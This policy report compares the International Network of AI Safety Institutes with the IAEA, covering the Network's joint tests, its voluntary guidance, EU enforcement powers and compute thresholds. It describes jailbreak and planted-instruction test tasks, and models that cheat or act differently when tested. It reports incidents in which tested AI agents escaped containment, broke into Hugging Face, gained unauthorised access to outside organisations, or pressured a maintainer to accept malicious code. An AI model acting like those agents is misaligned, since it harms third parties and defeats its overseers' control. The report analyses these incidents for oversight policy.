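# The International Network of AI Safety Institutes compared with the IAEA model

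## What is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and what has it done?

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a group of ten government bodies, nine national and one from the European Union, that test advanced artificial intelligence and study its risks. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). This report uses "the Network" for the group under either name. Its members run joint tests of AI models, and in 2026 they issued their first shared guidance for testers.

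Commentators often compare the Network to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which since 1957 has promoted peaceful nuclear technology and checked that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA has a founding treaty, a permanent staff and inspectors. People who want international oversight of AI ask how much of this the Network has or could acquire.

The UK and the US announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, around a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their core work is evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can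 help someone break into a computer system. The institutes concentrate on frontier models, meaning models at or near the most capable yet built. The governments at Bletchley were especially worried about what such models might do in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

The Network's members are quite unequal in funding and power. Araujo and colleagues put the UK institute's funding at £100 million until 2030 and the US institute's at $10 million for 2024/2025, with around a dozen staff. The EU's member, the AI Office, is the only one that regulates, and it does so across the whole European market. That power comes from EU law, and the other nine members do not gain it by belonging to the Network.

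### From Seoul to San Francisco

Ten countries and the EU signed the network's founding text, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), on 21 May 2024. They declared a shared ambition to develop an international network and said that cooperation "may include" sharing information about models and their risks, monitoring AI harms and safety incidents, and building evaluations together. Before the network's first meeting, CSIS, a Washington think tank, noted in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that the signatories had defined no specific goals or mechanisms.

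The membership changed between the signing and the launch. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but did not become members. Kenya had not signed, but the US announced it as a member that September. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The network's members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the US institute as chair. According to the launch fact sheet (2024) from NIST, the US standards agency, the members still had to discuss details of governance and structure, and how often to meet.

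The members had agreed on the Network's *Mission statement* (2024), which is about a page long and describes a forum for technical experts with four areas of work. They plan to research the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and share the most relevant results. They also plan to work towards common best practices for testing, possibly through joint exercises. They want to develop shared ways of interpreting test results, and to include countries at every level of development by sharing information and tools. The description of each area includes the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

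The text is not binding. It does not require members to test any given model, publish what they find or act on it, and it does not require AI companies to hand over their models. The members set up no common budget or secretariat, and no way of dealing with a member that does nothing. At the launch, NIST announced more than $11 million from individual governments and foundations for research on synthetic content, such as fake images and audio, including $7.2 million over four years from South Korea. None of this money was for running the Network.

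### Three joint tests

Most of the Network's published work comes from three joint testing exercises, in which several members tested the same models and compared methods and results. Each time, the members said they were mainly trying to learn how to test and that the scores mattered less.

The US, UK and Singapore institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024, as a pilot for the San Francisco meeting. They gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, three public tests: school mathematics problems (GSM8K), reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions (SQuAD2.0), and knowledge in fourteen languages (MMMLU). The teams wanted to see what would happen when three institutes ran the same tests, so it did not matter much that the first two were probably too easy to separate good models from one another.

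The three teams' scores on the mathematics problems differed by more than five percentage points, even though all three showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024) describes how the teams then shared code and output logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and in how long an answer the model could give. After the fix, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, compared with 96.4 for the US and 94.8 for the UK.

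The reading test produced a wider gap, which came from different prompting rather than a bug. The US team spent extra time refining its prompts and scored 82.7 on the F1 scale, which combines precision and recall. Singapore and the UK used basic instructions and scored 77.5 and 73.3. Both approaches are defensible, since refined prompts come closer to showing the best a model can do, and basic ones to showing what it does with little help. But a nine-point difference between two government teams, on one model and one public test, would be a serious problem if a legal limit depended on the score. Only the US ran the language test, where the model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili.

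In the second exercise, members tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the exercise and published a summary, the Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), on 10 February 2025. The members translated over 6,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers about privacy, violent and non-violent crime and intellectual property, or to bypass the models' safeguards ("jailbreaking"). A third model graded the answers, and human speakers of each language checked the grades.

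Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that human graders accepted on average 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The paper did not disclose which model was which. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, safeguards were weaker in English than in the best of the other languages.

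The more useful result was that the automatic grader disagreed with the humans in more than 5 per cent of cases in six of the ten languages, and in 18.9 per cent of cases in Japanese. Often the model had given a warning followed by the harmful help, and the grader had accepted the answer because of the warning. Human grading also had problems. The Canadian team, which judged Cantonese answers by Canadian law, found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

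The second exercise also covered cybersecurity. The UK ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and on a French government benchmark, while Japan and South Korea supplied translations. This time the members agreed on their prompts in advance, so they had much less to reconcile afterwards than in the pilot. The Network warned against taking the results as a sign that any system was safe or fit for release.

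The third and largest exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan a task and use tools such as email or a web browser to carry it out. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the half on cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that members prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages for the Singapore half, adding Hindi to the list and dropping Cantonese and Malay. Some tasks were plainly malicious. Others were innocent requests in which a file or web page contained a planted instruction to steal data. A third kind was innocent but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a batch of messages when one of them contains a password.

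One agent passed about 46 per cent of tasks on average and the other about 23 per cent, well below the rates in the chat exercise. These figures are hard to interpret. In the careless-handling tasks an agent failed if it could not work its tools, so clumsiness counted as danger. Clumsiness could also pass for safety. The Canadian team found that both agents did better in Farsi than in English when the user was innocent, even with a planted instruction in the way, and suspected that the agents were simply worse at following planted instructions in Farsi. They expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved. Two AI judges graded the runs alongside human annotators and disagreed with them in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, by the averages in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* (2025). (UK AISI is the UK's institute.)

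In the cybersecurity half, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models, Model E and Model F, on Cybench and on an easier set of 79 tasks called Intercode, varying one setting at a time. The choice of test affected the results far more than any setting did. Under standard conditions, Model E solved about two thirds of the Intercode tasks and a tenth of the Cybench tasks. Doubling the amount of text an agent could produce, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), made almost no difference.

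Faults in the test environment were a bigger worry. A keyword search found signs of them, such as missing files or dead connections, in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's. In one task the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, and that mistake alone caused four out of ten attempts to fail. The write-up also contradicts itself. Seah and colleagues found in their statistical analysis that Model E did worse as they raised the temperature, a setting for how random a model's output is, while Model F's performance stayed steady. They swap the two models in their closing recommendations, and UK AISI repeats the swapped version.

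The United States co-led the pilot but did not take part in the third exercise, although the testers used a version of Cybench that the US institute had built. The country had not left the Network, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed it among those at a directors' meeting in July 2025.

The network's exercises do not resemble inspections. In the first two, the members chose models that anyone can download, so they needed no company's permission. The third included closed models, which the members did not name.

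### A new name

The members met again in San Diego in the first week of December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and confirmed the change of name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) attributes the change to evolving priorities and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology. The UK became Network Coordinator, whose job for 2026 was to lead the drafting of best-practice documents. The UK government did not mention any authority over the other members.

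A less charitable reading, which has some support, is that the members were retreating from safety. The UK announcement uses the word "safety" only in the Network's old name, and the benefits it lists are public trust, adoption of AI and new jobs, whereas in 2024 the members had written of minimising harm. Two of the founding institutes had dropped the word from their names during 2025, when the UK's became the AI Security Institute and the US one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In February 2026 the members listed their points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026), but they left open whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real-world harm.

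However, the joint work had been about measurement from the start. In the 2024 pilot, under the old name, the members already said they were not trying to produce safety results. Singapore, Canada and Australia still call their bodies AI safety institutes. The change seems larger in how members describe the purpose of testing than in the testing they do together, though an institute that has dropped "safety" from its title may find it harder to defend spending on safety.

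### The 2026 guidance

The February list had eight points of agreement, among them that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, make their work repeatable, and consider different languages and cultures. In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning, and published a fuller document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. It covers tests graded by software, often another AI model, and assumes that the evaluator will use existing tests rather than write new ones.

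Much of the advice addresses problems the members had met in their own exercises. Evaluators should define the ability they want to measure and check that the test measures it. They should find out whether the model may have seen the questions in training, and whether the test has become so easy that it no longer separates strong models from each other. If an AI model does the grading, they should compare a sample of its grades with human ones.

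The document is most specific about capability elicitation, the work of adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows what it can do. Tuning prompts on the same questions used for the final score will overstate the model's ability, so the Network recommends splitting the questions three ways: two to five questions for first experiments, typically 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent kept unused until the end. It also recommends recording the exact model version, provider and settings, starting with small trial runs, and reading transcripts. Models sometimes cheat, for instance by looking up answers online. They may also behave differently when they notice a test, and may notice one without mentioning it.

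*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) does not cover tests of agents, red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards), studies of how far a model increases what a person can do, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, or the interpretation of results. The network's members sensibly chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably start there, but much of the evidence about dangerous misuse or loss of control has to come from the methods they left out.

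The guidance is voluntary. It is worded as what "evaluators should" do, and the Network cannot make evaluators, companies or even its own members follow it. Three members published essays on open questions alongside the guidance. In one, Canada's institute argued for the greatest possible openness about evaluations, except for details that could help an attacker, such as chemical or biological test data. In July 2026 the Network had the same ten members as at its launch. The next round of guidance will give particular attention to agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

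## What can the IAEA do that the Network cannot?

Unlike the Network, the IAEA can send inspectors into a country's nuclear plants, compare their measurements with the government's declarations, and report to the UN Security Council a government that breaks its commitments. The IAEA gets these powers from its founding treaty, the Statute, and from separate agreements with individual states. Governments built up these powers over about forty years, and the powers still depend on each state's consent.

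### The Statute and the Board

Governments agreed on the IAEA's Statute in October 1956, and it took effect the following year. It establishes two governing bodies. Every member state has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year and approves the budget. The Board of Governors, with 35 states, makes most of the decisions. The outgoing Board gives 13 seats to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, so the main nuclear powers always have a seat. The General Conference elects the other 22 members by region. Most Board decisions need only a simple majority, and no state has a veto.

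The Board appoints a Director General for four years to run the staff. Neither the Director General nor the staff may take instructions from any government. The agency has about 180 member states, more than 2,500 staff and a regular budget of over €400 million a year. Members pay for this budget on a scale modelled on the one for UN dues.

The IAEA checks a state's nuclear commitments through safeguards, which consist of declarations, measurements and inspections. Under the Statute, the agency applies safeguards only to materials and projects that it has supplied or supervised, and to anything else the states concerned ask it to cover. Where safeguards apply, the agency can examine the design of a reactor, require operating records, and send inspectors with "access at all times to all places and data" they need. But under the Statute, a country that built a reactor without the agency's help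 and did not ask for safeguards had no duty to let inspectors in.

### From single reactors to whole countries

In the 1960s the IAEA mostly checked single reactors or shipments of fuel, often because the country selling them required it. India, Israel and Pakistan still have agreements of this kind.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, greatly widened the IAEA's reach. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use, under a comprehensive safeguards agreement that each state signs with the agency. The treaty does not require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers (the US, Russia, the UK, France and China) to accept safeguards. They volunteer facilities for inspection, and JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, lists only ten selected facilities across all five countries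 in its table of the IAEA's 2024 findings.

Iraq had joined the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors working under a Security Council resolution found that it had been running a secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, which IAEA inspectors had visited regularly. Their routine inspections covered only the material Iraq had declared and did not extend to the rest of the site.

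The agency then began looking for undeclared activity as well. In 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to ask for special inspections of places that a state had not declared. Inspectors started swabbing surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. In 1997 the Board approved the model for an Additional Protocol, an agreement that each state can choose to sign. A state with a protocol reports on much more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and lets inspectors visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice.

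According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force by 30 June 2025, and 144 of them also had Additional Protocols. The agency can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the state has a protocol. Otherwise, its finding can cover only declared material. For 2024, JAEA lists 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. The IAEA found that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. In another 61, its finding covered only declared material because it was still assessing whether there was any undeclared material.

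The agency drew no conclusion about 15 states that still had the original small quantities protocol, an exemption for countries with very little nuclear material. According to the IAEA's account of safeguards in 2024, the Board decided in 2005 that this protocol was a weakness in the system. But each state has to agree to change or give up its protocol, so nearly twenty years later some had still not done so.

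### How a safeguards check works

Suppose that a state has a comprehensive agreement and a plant that makes nuclear fuel. It gives the IAEA the plant's design and a list of the nuclear material there, and then reports what comes in and goes out. From time to time the operator measures everything on the site. The basic sum is:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

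A hypothetical plant that starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 300 kg should have 400 kg left. If the operator measures 398 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for.

Inspectors check the operator's figures by counting and weighing containers, measuring radiation, and sending samples to a laboratory. They also check the seals and cameras that the agency keeps in place between visits. In 2024 the agency carried out over 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 facilities.

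A small gap is normal, because no measurement is exact and some material sticks to pipes and filters. Inspectors ask whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain, and whether it could hide enough material for a bomb. The agency uses 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as a planning figure for that amount. It inspects more often where a state could quickly turn the material into a weapon.

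If the agency finds a discrepancy, it asks the state to explain it, rechecks the records and may ask to visit other places. This can take years. Inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran that they visited in 2019 and 2020, and in 2025 the IAEA's Director General was still asking Iran to explain them.

Inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees, it calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board can also cut off the agency's help and ask the state to return supplied material, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent offender's membership rights. The agency cannot impose sanctions itself. That decision is up to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

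In 1992, North Korea declared a small amount of plutonium. IAEA inspectors caught the false declaration with fairly simple chemical tests on their samples, which suggested that the country had produced more. The agency asked for a special inspection of two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste, but North Korea refused. The Board reported the country to the Security Council in April 1993, but the inspectors still did not get into the sites.

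### Consent

A state chooses whether to join the IAEA and the NPT, and it decides separately whether to sign an Additional Protocol. It can reject individual inspectors, and it can leave the NPT with three months' notice.

Saudi Arabia is a current example. It has a comprehensive agreement and gave up its small quantities protocol in 2024. In September 2026, *Saudi Arabia could give UN nuclear watchdog greater inspection powers* (Martin, 2026) reported that the kingdom might accept wider inspections to help win approval for a nuclear deal with the US. The deal would reportedly allow it to enrich uranium to nearly 20 per cent. The IAEA could not order wider inspections. Saudi Arabia was considering them because it wanted the deal, much as reactor buyers in the 1960s accepted safeguards because the sellers insisted.

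The IAEA and the Network both rely on their members' consent. An IAEA member that signs a safeguards agreement consents in advance, and it breaks a binding commitment if it later turns inspectors away. The Network's members have made no such commitment and can decide each time whether to join a test or share a result.

### The two bodies side by side

| | The Network | The IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A non-binding mission statement from 2024 | A treaty in force since 1957, plus safeguards agreements with individual states |
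| Membership | Nine countries and the EU | About 180 states |
| Staff and money | No staff or common budget; members pay for their own work | Over 2,500 staff; regular budget of over €400 million a year from members |
| Standards | Voluntary guidance for testers | Safety standards that bind the agency itself and projects it assists, and are otherwise mostly voluntary |
| Access | No right of access to any model | Declared nuclear material in most countries, and more places under an Additional Protocol |
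| Inspection | None; members run joint tests | Regular inspections, with measurements, samples, seals and cameras |
| Response to a breach | None | The Board can demand a remedy, cut off help and report the state to the Security Council |

The two bodies are most alike in standards. The IAEA has written far more of them over decades, but a government that runs its own reactors without the agency's help can generally ignore them, just as an AI evaluator can ignore the Network's guidance. The bodies differ most in access, because the IAEA could not measure anything or find a breach without it.

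### What the members can do at home

Individual members may have powers that the Network lacks, but most of the institutes cannot compel companies. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) points out that the UK's institute has tested many advanced models but cannot make a company hand one over, delay a release or strengthen a safeguard. Wählisch adds that an institute that criticises a company too strongly may lose access to the company's next model. Companies can also mention government testing in their own reports without disclosing what the testers found.

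The US institute, which NIST now calls CAISI, works in a similar way. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes the institute's task as collaborating with leading American developers. CAISI has since published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, but it does not enforce them.

The exception is the EU's AI Office, which has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Under the EU's AI Act, the Office can first demand documents, then evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it, and finally require the company to reduce a risk or take the model off the EU market, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026).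 The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is enough to bring a fine, as a lawyer explained in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and access to the computers that host it. They can ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, and can make the company switch off logs that would show it what they were testing. In urgent cases, the Commission can block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the law.

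In some ways this goes further than the IAEA's powers, because the Commission deals directly with companies and can fine them, whereas the IAEA deals with governments and cannot fine anyone. It also strengthens the Commission's bargaining position. Before August the Commission could only ask companies to cooperate, and according to The Next Web, months passed before Anthropic agreed in June to open its Mythos model to EU officials.

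The Office is small for this job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports over 40 in the AI safety unit, out of more than 140 staff. Christoph cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

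The Network cannot direct the AI Office to use these powers. The Office must also protect business secrets, so it could not simply pass a company's files to the other nine members.

The IAEA's inspectors have a duty under the Statute to check the agency's own operations as well as those of states, but the Network has no one to check its members' testing. That testing can go wrong. Wählisch describes an incident in July 2026 in which an agent under evaluation by the UK institute tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, using fake identities to pressure a maintainer. The institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. It found the problem itself and published an account.

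### An illustration: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, and it disclosed the finding the next day, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. No AI agency with inspection rights existed, so the case can only illustrate what one might have added.

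OpenAI led the main investigation itself. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names three outside organisations that helped: the security company CrowdStrike and the research groups METR and Redwood Research. None belongs to the Network.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an inquiry in which two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July. Earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to fix the problem were out of scope. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the investigation's terms. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments.

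This was still a serious investigation. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and how they reasoned, and twice invited the researchers back when they asked for more. METR reported that, apart from the removals it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions. But METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions. An inspector with a right to enter would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

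An agency with rights like the IAEA's could have chosen what period to investigate and gone back to May, when Forlini reports that the activities leading to the break-in began. It could have asked for the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents, which the company did not publish. It could have questioned anyone who worked on the evaluation, examined the monitoring records, and returned later to check whether the repairs worked. It might still have kept some details from the public, since IAEA staff must protect industrial secrets, but the agency would have decided what to report to its governing board.

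It could also have looked beyond OpenAI. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien want the US Congress to ask all leading companies how often their models went outside their authorised limits in the past year, and how many of those cases they disclosed. They note that US federal law doesn't require companies to report such incidents, and that this one probably fell below the thresholds in state laws. In *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, MacKenzie reports that a group of AI policy organisations asked the US government to open an independent investigation.

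Inspection rights would probably not have prevented the break-in. The agents acted within days, and OpenAI's own monitoring missed it. The United States would also have had to agree beforehand to let international inspectors examine unreleased models inside an American company. The IAEA still has no such right of access to US nuclear facilities, because the US chooses which ones to offer.

The EU's AI Office, a Network member, did use legal powers over the case, though it acted for the EU and not for the Network. Citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Constantin (2026) wrote in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that the Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations in a separate incident. Both companies had already supplied documents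 voluntarily, but the Office considered the documents insufficient. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal cases, which it could open that month or in January.

It is uncertain whether the AI Act covers the incidents. Lawyers told Constantin that the Act's exemption for research covers testing. That could be a strong defence for OpenAI, because the model that played the largest part in the break-in was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release.

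## Is the IAEA the right standard for judging the Network?

The IAEA is a good standard for judging whether anyone could verify an agreement between governments to limit AI, but a poor one for judging the Network's work so far. Governments have made no such agreement, and the Network's members never offered to monitor compliance with one.

### What each body is for

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight things that international bodies could do about advanced AI. The first four in the table concern research and the spread of the technology, and the last four concern rules. The right-hand column gives the closest nuclear equivalent for each.

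| Function | The Network | The IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Joint tests, mostly about how to test | Runs laboratories and supports research |
| Building consensus on benefits and risks | Eight points of agreement on testing | Expert meetings and reports |
| Developing the technology | No | No |
| Giving countries access to it | Shares some information and tools | Provides training and equipment, and keeps a reserve of reactor fuel |
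| Setting standards | Voluntary guidance for testers | Safety standards, mostly voluntary |
| Helping others apply them | A little, among members | Advice and expert visits |
| Monitoring compliance | No | Safeguards |
| Controlling inputs | No | Tracks nuclear material, while governments control exports |

Ho and colleagues also set out which functions each goal requires. To harmonise their regulations, governments need common standards and help in applying them, but not monitoring. They do need monitoring, and some control of inputs, to keep their rivalry from becoming dangerous. Most of the Network's work helps with harmonising, so its lack of inspectors is not a failure in that work. The same lack would severely weaken a body meant to restrain an AI race between the US and China.

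In 2023 Ho and colleagues could not name any international effort that monitored compliance, and the Network has not begun doing so. Supporters have sometimes described the Network more ambitiously than its mission statement does. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists collectively mitigating the harms of advanced AI among the Network's aims. Anyone who expects that of the Network can fairly ask what it would do about a developer that refused to cooperate.

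### The case for the comparison

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that the world "urgently" needs something like the IAEA for AI, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Such a body would need something for its inspectors to count.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, as the basis for regulation. Governments often learn what a model can do only after a company has trained it, but the company plans the amount of compute in advance. Several laws therefore apply extra scrutiny to models whose training compute exceeds a threshold, commonly 10²⁶ operations.

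Frontier training also needs huge data centres and a steady supply of advanced chips, so Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods under nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide.

Belfield thought the largest training run could grow from 2 × 10²⁵ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-4, to 2 × 10²⁹ by 2030. That would take tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about what a city of a million people uses. The research group Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

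Seeing a building does not show what its chips are doing, however. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, set out the company's worries about AI that designs its own successors. A passage quoted in Chinese by 龙, in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*, warns that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer who secretly carried on during a pause might inherit the lead. To detect such runs, Belfield proposes that auditors send cryptographic puzzles to random chips. If a chip replied late, the auditor would learn that it was in use, possibly for an undeclared run, but would still have to find out what for.

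### What cheaper training does to the case

Belfield assumed progress would keep depending on ever more compute, and acknowledged that the proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly. Anthropic's recent figures suggest algorithms have done so.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that set new performance records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports the figure and Kaplan's view that training compute is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do. If training compute grew steadily from GPT-4, released in 2023, to Belfield's figure for 2030, the largest training run of 2026 would use about 10²⁷ operations.

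The comparison is imperfect because Kaplan was talking about most models and Belfield about the largest. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called the figures really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's biggest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶.

Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold every two years. The plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink like this. A run of 10²⁶ operations would now take a large installation, about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working for 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed. At the estimated rate, about 2,900 chips could do the same job after two years, and 290 after four.

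Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June the company has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, although it expects this to cover more of its own models than of most rivals'. A lower threshold would add to regulators' workload, and Epoch AI projects that any fixed threshold will cover a large number of models over time. Regulators would have to raise the threshold to keep their workload manageable, but lower it to keep up with better algorithms.

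No other single number has replaced compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but pointed out that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Radar Digital notes that Anthropic did not test all the models in the same way.

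A weaker form of Belfield's argument still holds. McCandlish still regards compute as an important basis for AI research, and inspectors could monitor the largest data centres regardless of the size of any one run. But they could no longer identify dangerous runs by their size, so they would have to test the models. The Network specialises in testing, but its members would need access to unreleased models, and most members have no right to it.

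### Copying, disagreement and enforcement

Critics most readily object that software can be copied. If a thief copies a model's weights, the original stays in place, and an inventory check like the IAEA's would find nothing missing.

Supporters of inspection reply that governments should monitor the hardware instead. That would help detect a new training run, but would do little about weights that had already leaked. Someone with the weights can run the model without repeating the training, using far fewer chips than training requires.

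Miles Brundage, one of Ho's co-authors, thinks computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* (2025), he judged that an agency might well keep track of the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but would find the top hundred much harder. It might also struggle to notice that a company had switched off a safety feature because it was slowing research. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, which left time for diplomacy. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours or even seconds, though nobody knows yet.

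Another objection is that governments do not agree about the danger of AI. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that the atomic bombs dropped in the Second World War made the nuclear risk plain to everyone, whereas experts still dispute whether, when and how AI might threaten global security.

Brundage replies that people already agree on a few things. Hardly anyone wants AI to escape human control or make biological weapons easy to build, so governments could start with a bare minimum of rules. Nuclear history also supports the objection less than it seems to, because agreement about the danger was not enough and rivals also had to think the terms were fair. Everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do in 1946, when the US proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union still rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to preserve American dominance.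 The IAEA was not created until 1957.

Critics also say that the IAEA has often failed to make countries comply. Wasil's example is Iran, which ran a secret nuclear programme in the late 1990s and early 2000s. After whistleblowers revealed it, IAEA inspectors found violations and the agency reported Iran to the Security Council. The sanctions that followed led to the 2015 deal, in which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections. The United States badly weakened the deal in 2018 by withdrawing from it and reimposing sanctions.

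Wasil's other two cases concern the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has similar powers and can launch a special inspection at 12 hours' notice. In 2021 the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights for breaking the chemical weapons treaty, but Russia's support for Syria blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the US concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council and faced American sanctions, but the OPCW opened no official investigation.

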